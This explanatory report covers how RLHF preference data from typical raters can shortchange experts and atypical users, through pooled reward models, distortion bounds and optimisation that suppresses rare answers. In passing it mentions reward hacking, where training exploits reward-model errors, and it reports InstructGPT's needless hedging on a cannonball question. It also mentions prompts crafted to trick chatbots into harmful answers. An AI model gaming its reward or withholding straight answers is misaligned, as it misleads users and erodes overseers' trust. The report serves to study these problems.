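# How Well Preference Data from Typical Raters Serves Expert and Atypical Users

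## How preference training works and whose preferences it uses

Preference training is the stage of building a chat assistant in which developers adjust a language model based on which answers people prefer. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and then train the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the people who choose are paid raters and some are ordinary users, and in the standard procedure a single scoring model represents all of them. That leaves open how well the finished assistant suits someone whose needs are uncommon among the raters, such as a kidney specialist, an autistic user, or a speaker of a regional dialect.

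### From a pair of answers to an assistant

Developers begin with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet. Such a model is poor at conversation. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them.

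Later developers followed the method used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise choices, since an ordering of nine answers contains 36 of them.

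From these pairs the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is itself a language model, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as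 probable as possible.

The formula has no symbol for the rater, so differences between raters show up in the size of the reward gap. If u(A) and u(B) are how much one person values two answers, that person picks A with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β is the sharpness of their choices, which papers often discuss as temperature. A careful rater has a high β and nearly always picks the answer they value more, while a tired or uncertain one has a low β and picks almost at random. Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the difference in value, so a small reward gap can mean that people hardly care, that they choose carelessly, or that they care a great deal and disagree.

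Many rating screens let raters show how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before they fit the reward model, according to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*. A rater who slightly prefers the tidier layout then counts as much as one who could not have used the other answer at all.

Once the reward model exists, the raters can go home. In the optimisation step the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise is

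expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the assistant during training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and π₀ is the model it started from. Expected reward is the average score of the answers π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π comes to favour answers that π₀ would rarely have generated. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Many papers call it β, which can be confused with choice sharpness. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. They added the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and training an assistant to maximise its score without limit ends up exploiting the approximation's errors.

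The assistant that best balances this trade-off gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(x, y)/λ), the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If λ is 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about seven.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves this relation for the reward. An answer's reward equals λ times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the assistant directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. DPO still assumes that everybody's choices reflect one hidden score.

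After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text, developers no longer rely on preferences alone. They also reward the model for correct answers where a computer can check them, as in much of mathematics and programming. In the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, Lambert counts about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and a final stage of some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Preferences keep most of their influence over what no program can check, such as tone, length, layout and how much to explain. Lambert gives the example of two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation. One briskly tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while the other is sympathetic and first acknowledges the stress. Neither is incorrect, and people will differ over which they prefer, but a reward model has to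 rank one above the other.

### The people, and lately the machines, that choose

The best-documented raters are still those used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Ouyang and colleagues screened for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But they also measured how often candidates' rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75%, which made candidates with unusual preferences less likely to be hired.

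Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. More than a third had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The percentages are rough because so few replied, but the contractors clearly weren't a representative sample of the people who use chat assistants, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim they were. They describe their model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

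The researchers influenced the model through their instructions to raters. They suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the raters' choices then shaped the reward. For example, when someone asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it, which would irritate anybody who wanted a straight answer.

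Raters also had to guess what the customer wanted from the text alone, because they had not written the prompts and could not see the circumstances behind them. The researchers generally told them to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. This was sensible quality control, but it meant that the data would tend to contain no choices for the prompts that most needed a specialist's judgment.

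To test how far the reward model depended on its particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, fitted reward models to four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices had been used in the fitting. New contractors who had not been screened also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the original raters. The model had therefore learned more than the individual quirks of forty people. But the new contractors came from the same two vendors, and comparing InstructGPT with a model that had no preference training was an easy test. The experiment did not test how well the model serves users who differ from the whole pool of contractors.

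The practice of pooling many paid raters' choices spread from there. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the standard reward model as fit to the aggregate choices of many crowdworkers. They trace the assumptions behind it, which are that preferences exist, that they can be measured, and that a higher score means better behaviour. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, where an engineer can define success. Lambert and colleagues see a conflict when developers apply the same methods to language and reduce many people's desires to a single function.

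Live users also supply preference data. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can declare a tie. Many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users are judging answers to their own questions, so they don't have to guess what the asker meant, but the data come only from those who choose to give feedback. Lambert notes that companies differ in whether they train on such feedback or only use it to compare models.

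The paid work has become more professional. Data vendors now organise it through contracts, and Lambert considers one worth about half a million dollars small. Demand for mathematics and programming data is so high that buyers must book it weeks ahead. Developers also use other language models as judges, a practice called AI feedback. In a newer variant, a model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. Whose preferences count is still a question with both methods, because an AI judge's ratings depend on the instructions people gave it and the preferences learned in its own training, and a rubric reflects its author's priorities.

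### What laboratories disclose about their raters

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick think the organisations that build applications should answer whose preferences they include and how they weigh them. Anthropic partly answers these questions in its recent documents. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5 and dates from the model's release on the European Union market in July, confirms that the company trained on preference data. It also states that Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback, for instance through the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow it, and that it may include data from employees' use of internal models. The summary does not make clear whether Anthropic uses a thumbs-up as a judgement that informs the reward or only as permission to use the conversation.

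ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy provisions, reproduces a clause about paid raters from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the clause, Anthropic says it works with data platforms whose workers carry out "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and commits to working with platforms that pay fairly and keep workplaces safe. The clause does not include the number of workers, and neither it nor the summary for Opus 5 gives the raters' countries, languages or fields of training, or how often two of them agree. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the undisclosed items for two other Anthropic models of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

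One company's papers are weak evidence about a whole industry. The Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced new indicators on how developers acquire data. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. An outsider can therefore show that two kinds of people prefer different answers, but can rarely show whose preferences trained a given product. The InstructGPT paper, now four years old, still gives more information about its raters than Anthropic's 2026 summary gives about Anthropic's raters.

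### Four kinds of rarity

People discussing who loses out from preference training often refer to "the tail", the rare part of a distribution, without saying which distribution they mean. They could mean any of at least four, and a remedy for problems in the tail of one may not help in the tail of another.

Rare users are people whose needs or ways of communicating are uncommon among the raters. Their requests may be ordinary. For example, a blind user may ask for a recipe in the same words as everyone else but want the answer formatted differently, because a table that looks tidy on a screen can be tedious to hear read aloud.

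Rare prompts are requests with few examples in the training data, whoever sends them. In the InstructGPT data, about 46% of customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and under 2% asked the model to extract information from a text. At least 96% of the prompts were in English, and the rest were in more than twenty other languages. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could still follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its training data included few examples of either. However, it often replied in English to people who had written in another language.

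Rare answers are ones that the starting model π₀ seldom writes, even to a common prompt. An example is a one-line reply to a question that usually draws five paragraphs. The KL penalty discourages such answers, so a user who wants one depends on the reward being high enough to outweigh the penalty.

The reward model makes an extreme error when it gives an answer a score far from what the raters would say on reflection. Most errors may be small, but optimisation favours high-scoring answers, and some of the highest scores belong to answers that the reward model has badly overrated. This would be a problem even if all raters and users had the same preferences, so evidence of it alone does not show how well preference training serves users with minority preferences.

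### Expertise, mistakes and differences of taste

Confusing expert raters with expert users can lead to misreading the evidence. An expert rater is someone a developer has screened for training in the subject and pays to judge answers, while an expert user is an expert whom the assistant serves. Hiring physicians as raters improves the odds of catching a wrong dose, but it does not by itself produce an assistant that suits physicians. A physician judging an answer to a patient's question should favour plain words and explained terms, which a physician using the assistant may not want. Direct comparisons of expert and crowd labels are mainly evidence about what raters know.

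The other confusion is between a mistake and a real difference in preference. A rater who picks an answer with the wrong dose because it reads well has made a mistake, and would change the choice on learning the facts. A rater who likes a warm opening sentence that the eventual user finds distracting simply has different taste. Better-informed raters would make fewer mistakes, but the difference in taste would remain.

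Rater mistakes and sincere disagreement can look exactly alike in preference data. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If we assume for simplicity that every comparison is equally hard, raters with identical preferences would agree this often if each slipped about one time in six. Raters who never slipped would agree just as often if one in six sincerely preferred the other answer on each comparison. The Bradley-Terry model would assign the same reward in both cases. That reward is about right for everyone if the disagreement comes from slips, but if the disagreement is sincere, it is wrong for a sixth of the raters on every comparison.

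Asking raters the same question again could distinguish these cases, because a careless rater will sometimes change their answer, while a rater with a settled minority preference will not. Developers seldom have this data. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label each of most InstructGPT comparisons. They acknowledged that this hid where their raters disagreed, and they doubted that the average rater's preference was always the right target. They suggested that developers might want to give more weight to the choices of a minority group's members on text that disproportionately affects that group.

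When raters and users want different things, the harm to users may be small or large. Users may barely notice a slightly chattier assistant, or may fix it with one line of instruction, and some minority preferences will match the majority's anyway. The loss could also be severe for a few people and not show up in an average across all users.

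## What theory says about pooling different people's choices

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that everyone's choices come from one hidden set of scores. When people disagree, no such set exists, but fitting the formula still produces one. Theorists have worked out what those scores measure and how much worse an assistant trained on them can be than the best available assistant.

### What a pooled reward model measures

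*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, what they knew about the subject or how closely they were reading.

Their main theorem describes the scores that result. Suppose people compare all pairs of answers to a prompt equally often, the supply of comparisons is unlimited, and the reward model can give any answer any score. The fitted model then ranks the answers by Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats another one:

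BC(a) = average over the answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so an answer that won 60% of its comparisons gets a score that implies a 60% chance of winning, averaged over its opponents. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance against every opponent, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, all by the same margin, the model gives all three answers equal scores and predicts a tie in every pair.

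Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers which answers they find helpful, and some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so answers that mention the grant lose most comparisons and the trained chatbot offers less information about it. The majority gains a little, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. Answers that mention the grant are better on average across all users, but the reward model ranks them lower. This harm depends on income being hidden from the reward model. If students mention their income in the prompt, the model could learn to score answers to those prompts differently.

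The two rankings differ because average utility adds up how much each person values an answer, while Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, adds up the answer's percentile in each person's own ranking. A low-income student may value grant information far above everything else, but it gets no more credit under Borda count than if the student only slightly preferred it. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always a fault, because an assistant that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

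Pooling people's choices sometimes preserves the ranking by average utility. Borda count provably gives the same ranking when each person's departures from the average are independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. Careless mistakes may nearly meet this condition, but differences in income or expertise do not, because they matter much more for some answers than for others.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's rank under this rule depends on which other answers developers compare it with. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of user disagree sharply about two answers, and both find a third answer middling. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to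 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

### How noise reveals strength of preference

A numerical example shows when pooling people's choices gets the average utility wrong. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, A and B, and 80% of users prefer A by 0.1 while 20% prefer B by 1.0. B has the higher average utility, by 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with sharpness β.

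| Choice sharpness β | Share of the majority picking B | Share of the minority picking B | Share of all comparisons B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 99.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 26.9% | almost 100% | 41.5% |

With two answers, the one that wins more comparisons has the higher Borda count. The reward model therefore scores B higher at β = 1, barely higher at β = 5 and lower than A at β = 10, although everyone's utilities are the same in each row. As β grows without limit, B's share of wins falls to 20%, the fraction of people who prefer B.

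The noise in people's choices carries information about how much they care. The majority hardly care, so at β = 1 they choose almost at random and each adds only a slight lead for A. Members of the minority care ten times as much, and each adds a lead for B about nine times as large. At β = 10 the minority's lead per person is only about twice the majority's, because the minority already pick B almost every time and stronger preferences can't raise that rate much further.

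This is awkward for developers, who usually want consistent raters. They are right to want consistency when a question has a correct answer, but when people sincerely differ, it removes evidence about who has the most at stake. Graded ratings would supply that evidence directly, but developers commonly reduce them to a win or a loss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average utility, because populations with different averages can make identical choices. Shirali and colleagues reach the same conclusion about anonymous data. They also find that developers can partly correct the training objective just by knowing which choices came from the same person.

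### Detecting hidden disagreement

Although comparisons can't always reveal the average, they can show where people disagree. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, replaces an answer's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version the model gives each answer a mean m and a standard deviation s, and predicts choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

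where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. A large s pulls every prediction towards 50%. The model can therefore fit an answer that wins about half its comparisons against strong and weak opponents alike, which no single score could do. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a fixed set of score levels. Neither spread measures uncertainty from a shortage of data, and both can persist however much data the developer collects.

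They summarise a whole data set with r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. They tested this on a set of Anthropic's comparisons, where raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. Using means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model had no information about which instruction a rater had followed.

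The researchers also used the spread of scores to make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The version with fixed score levels did so 13% of the time when the researchers scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

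This was a favourable test, because the two sets of instructions conflicted by design. Developers also can't tell from a wide spread who disagrees or why. Caution helps when disagreement is a sign of danger, as it was here. But Pell Grant information could also have a wide spread, since most customers find it slightly unhelpful and a few badly need it. A developer who scored answers by a low percentile might then suppress it further. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to read the answers with wide spreads and look for the cause.

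### How much average utility pooling can lose

To measure the damage, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a ratio from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

Distortion compares the average utility users could have had with the average utility they get, where each person's utility for an answer is between 0 and 1. It is calculated for the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users in that worst case could have had answers worth twice as much to them on average.

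In the 80/20 case, suppose everyone's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them. A then averages 0.08 and B averages 0.20, so a method that picks A has a distortion of 2.5. This ratio depends heavily on the zero point, which cannot be inferred from choices. If the majority instead value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, they make the same choices, but the averages become 0.80 and 0.92 and the distortion is only 1.15. A large distortion in theory can therefore accompany a small loss in practice.

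Gölz and colleagues first show that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. (The exact figure is β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).) A variation on the 80/20 case shows why. At a sharpness just above 5, A and B win equally often. If 99 different answers replace A, each worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority, users split evenly on every pair of answers. B can't be identified from the data, so any method has to guess. It will nearly always pick an answer with an average utility of 0.08 when 0.20 was available. The resulting distortion is almost 2.5, close to the limit of 2.55 at that sharpness.

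The factor β/2 comes from the S-shape of the logistic curve. Per unit of utility, a very mild preference shifts the vote up to about β/2 times as much as the strongest possible preference does. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a person who picks their least preferred answer over their most preferred one 1% of the time. β is then about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

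If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle do better, because users who pick B over one alternative tend to pick it over the others too. The standard methods don't use this pattern, and Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to them.

RLHF does worse than the limit. Without a KL penalty, its worst-case distortion lies between about β and about β²/4. Gölz and colleagues show by construction that with a KL penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has a good, a fair and a poor answer. Nearly all users value the good answer at 1, the fair one at 1/β and the poor one at 0, while a tiny minority values the poor answer at 1 and the others at 0.

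Nearly every comparison in the data is between the good answer and either the fair or the poor one, and the good answer almost always wins. Because of the minority's votes, the poor answer loses slightly less often than the fair one, so it gets a higher reward. This would not matter if the assistant could give the good answer, but the starting model almost never writes it, so the KL penalty prevents the assistant from learning to give it. The assistant instead learns to give the poor answer, since its reward is higher than the fair one's.

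If comparisons with the good answer outnumber the rest heavily enough, a minority of one user in 40 can cause this at β = 5, and users' average utility is then about an eighth of what the fair answer would have given them. At β = 10, one user in 5,000 is enough, and the fraction is about a five-hundredth. In both cases the minority gets the answer it prefers at everyone else's expense, so the exponential result is not by itself evidence that RLHF neglects minorities.

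Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, doesn't use scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture within the KL limit would beat more than half the time. Such a mixture always exists, for the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has a strategy nobody can beat on average. Those other mixtures include the one with the highest average utility, and from this Gölz and colleagues show that the method's distortion is at most about β/2, the best guarantee possible. But that guarantee doesn't protect minorities either. When there are two answers and the KL limit doesn't bind, Nash learning picks the one that wins more comparisons, which is A in the 80/20 case at β = 10.

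The exponential result for RLHF depends on how developers collect the data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace it to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko and colleagues find that, for RLHF with clipping, which caps extreme rewards, distortion is of order β × B in a representative range of penalty strengths, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If some answer is a thousand times as common in the data as in the output, B is about 7. The mismatch is extreme in the three-answer construction. When answers have the same distribution in the data and the output, distortion is of order β, which is the best any method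 can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

Developers should be close to the matched case if they ask people to compare answers sampled from the model they are about to train, and may be further from it if they reuse comparisons of other models' answers. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF in the matched case can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The theorem is weaker than this description, because it shows only that RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. At a sharpness of 4.6, even that best possible guarantee allows users to get less than half of the achievable average.

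### The sign estimator

These limits hold for the worst population, so a method that assumes something about the population may do better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, first work out whose preferences the standard fitting procedure discounts. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that feature differences between the compared answers follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward reflects an average of users' preferences, weighted by the variance of each user's choices. This gives heavy weight to people who waver and almost none to people who are nearly always certain. People may be certain because they care a great deal or because they know the subject, so the procedure could discount experts as well as people with unusual needs.

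In one example, 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by M points. The reward model ranks the majority's answer first no matter how large M is.

The proposed repair, the sign estimator, changes only the fitting objective. The standard objective pushes the model's predicted percentages towards the observed ones. The sign estimator instead minimises the number of choices that the ranking gets wrong. The best scores by this measure rank the majority's choice higher in each pair, whether the majority is 51% or 90%. If people's departures from the average are symmetric, the majority's choice is also the answer with the higher average utility, so the ranking is correct even without a record of who chose what.

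In a test with simulated users calibrated to real people, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and the true average preference from 63° to 41°. Disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12% to 8%. Aouad and colleagues did not build symmetry into this simulation, so the method can help even when the symmetry assumption isn't exactly true. But the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons.

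The symmetry assumption is wrong for people with rare, strong needs because it requires any group well above the average to have a counterpart equally far below it. In the 80/20 case, B's average lead is 0.12, but the majority are 0.22 below that average and the minority are 0.88 above it. At β = 10, the sign estimator ranks A first, as the standard procedure does. It also would not help the 30% in Aouad and colleagues' own example, where the population is similarly lopsided.

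### Who can lose when the average is good

Even a perfect estimate of average utility doesn't show how evenly an assistant benefits its users. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0.

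Borda count picks medium summaries, which average only 1, even though long and short summaries each average 1.33. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But always writing long summaries would give two thirds of users nothing, while medium summaries give everybody something. Whether Borda count's choice is a mistake therefore depends on whether only the average matters.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend distortion to groups. A group's distortion compares the average utility its members get with what they would get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group. A guarantee for the whole population does not carry over to the groups within it. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They considered the whole population and groups defined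 by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home.

Compared with serving a random coffee, Nash learning raised satisfaction in the population as a whole but lowered it in several groups. In the worst-affected group, the average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with random service. The paper's method, GLHF, lowered that figure to 1.08 by training one assistant that takes a user's group memberships into account. It does this even though groups overlap. For example, an older coffee expert with children belongs to several groups but can drink only one coffee at a time.

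In a parallel study, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with Nash learning. These ratings show how the method behaves when preferences follow the personas, but they are not evidence about real readers. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the size of the improvement there is only illustrative.

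The conditions for the guarantee are hard to meet for rare users. Developers must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. They also need more users to reach a given accuracy as the group shrinks. If 10,000 users are enough for a group that is half the population, a group that is 1% needs 500,000. Group membership must also help predict preferences. If a group's members disagree as much as everyone else does, its worst-case guarantee is still only about β/2.

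*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how pooling affects individuals. It assumes, as Aouad and colleagues do, that utility is a weighted sum of features, and it measures each person's welfare relative to an assistant that chooses between two answers by tossing a coin. If training and later use involve the same mix of requests, pooled fitting gives each person the same expected welfare as they would get from a lottery that draws a rater at random for each request and follows that rater's choice. The more choices someone supplied on that kind of request, the better their odds of being drawn.

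The lottery describes a model that reproduces the raters' percentages, but optimisation can make a model favour the more popular answer much more strongly than the raters did. In the 80/20 case at β = 10, a model that followed a random rater would give answer B 41.5% of the time. An assistant that started with A and B equally likely and was trained with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 would give B only about 3% of the time.

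Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers. Some people were worse off under a model fitted to the pooled choices than with the coin toss, and some were worse off even under a model that maximised average utility exactly. The researchers then maximised the average while keeping every individual's welfare above a set floor. Raising the floor lowered the average, and protecting a small number of people accounted for the drop. MaxMin-RLHF is an extreme version of this approach that maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

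These figures depend on describing each answer by 15 features. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 are enough in practice. If none of the features captures what a person needs, that person's measured welfare won't reflect it either.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that nobody gains by lying when choices are perfectly sharp, which seems to conflict with a warning by Siththaranjan and colleagues that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. The findings differ because Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each request as a separate vote between two answers, where an honest vote is always best. Under Borda count, when there are at least three answers, a voter can help a favourite by voting against its main rival, even where they prefer that rival to the answer it is compared with.

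### Assumptions that real raters break

The bounds on distortion assume that everyone chooses with the same sharpness (β). In the 80/20 case, B wins 58% of comparisons if the minority choose carefully (β = 10) and the majority hurry (β = 1). If the two groups swap β values, B wins 36%, although everyone values the answers the same as before. People who judge answers in a second language or outside their own field may choose less sharply, and their preferences would then count for less.

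The same bounds assume that people's errors are random, so that each person is always more likely to pick the answer they value more. Raters who pick an answer with the wrong dose because it reads well all err in the same direction. If most raters do this, collecting more votes only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. The Borda theorem still describes the resulting ranking, because it depends only on the choices people make, but that ranking may not be close to what people would want on reflection.

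In most of these analyses, people compare the same few answers to a single prompt many times. Most InstructGPT comparisons, however, had only one label, so the reward model had to generalise from similar prompts. Gölz and colleagues deliberately leave this step out of their analysis.

The assumption with the most serious consequences for atypical users is that raters are a random sample of users, which the InstructGPT contractors were not. In the lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, if no rater in the pool is similar to a user, the draw cannot pick someone who shares that user's needs. In the worked example, the 20% who prefer B do supply choices. If only the majority had, B would have won 47.5% of comparisons at β = 1, and the reward model would have ranked it second however badly the other users needed it.

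## What optimisation does to rare answers and rare prompts

Optimisation can amplify a mild preference among raters until the assistant almost never writes the less popular kind of answer. Answers that were already rare are most at risk of disappearing, because the KL penalty favours the answers the starting model wrote most often.

### Why a small reward gap can nearly eliminate an answer

For a single prompt, the algorithm tries to maximise

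Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers y. The distribution that maximises this, written in full, is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Put this into the objective and the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

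λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best possible assistant is π\* itself.

Suppose the starting model answers a medical question in a terse expert style 10% of the time and in a chattier common style the other 90%. The reward for the expert style is 1 point lower, which in the Bradley-Terry model means raters chose it in 27% of comparisons. The expert style starts with odds of 1 to 9, and optimisation multiplies those odds by e^(−1/λ).

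| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of expert-style answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.0005% |

At λ = 0.1, the assistant would write about one expert-style answer in every 200,000, even though raters favoured that style in more than a quarter of their choices. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, so the loss could be less extreme. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving λ.

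*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could write, and calls this a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few answers. The proof is correct, but it is of little use to a user whose answer is left with so low a probability that they would have to ask 200,000 times to get it.

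### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute this to the starting model. At λ = 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by the odds with which raters prefer one to the other. The trained model therefore reproduces the raters' percentages only if it started with even odds between the two answers. In the example above, raters chose the expert style 27% of the time, but the starting odds of 1 to 9 reduce its final share to 3.9%. This happens even when the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly. No reward can make the trained model produce an answer that the starting model never writes.

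*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, and says the KL penalty only counteracts it. A result from Xiao and colleagues also supports this. With no penalty, if 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the best assistant always gives the first.

The two explanations apply at opposite extremes of λ. A high λ keeps the model close to its starting point, so rare answers stay rare, while a low λ lets the reward dominate, so slightly less popular answers disappear. An answer that is both rare and slightly less popular will therefore be rare or absent at either extreme.

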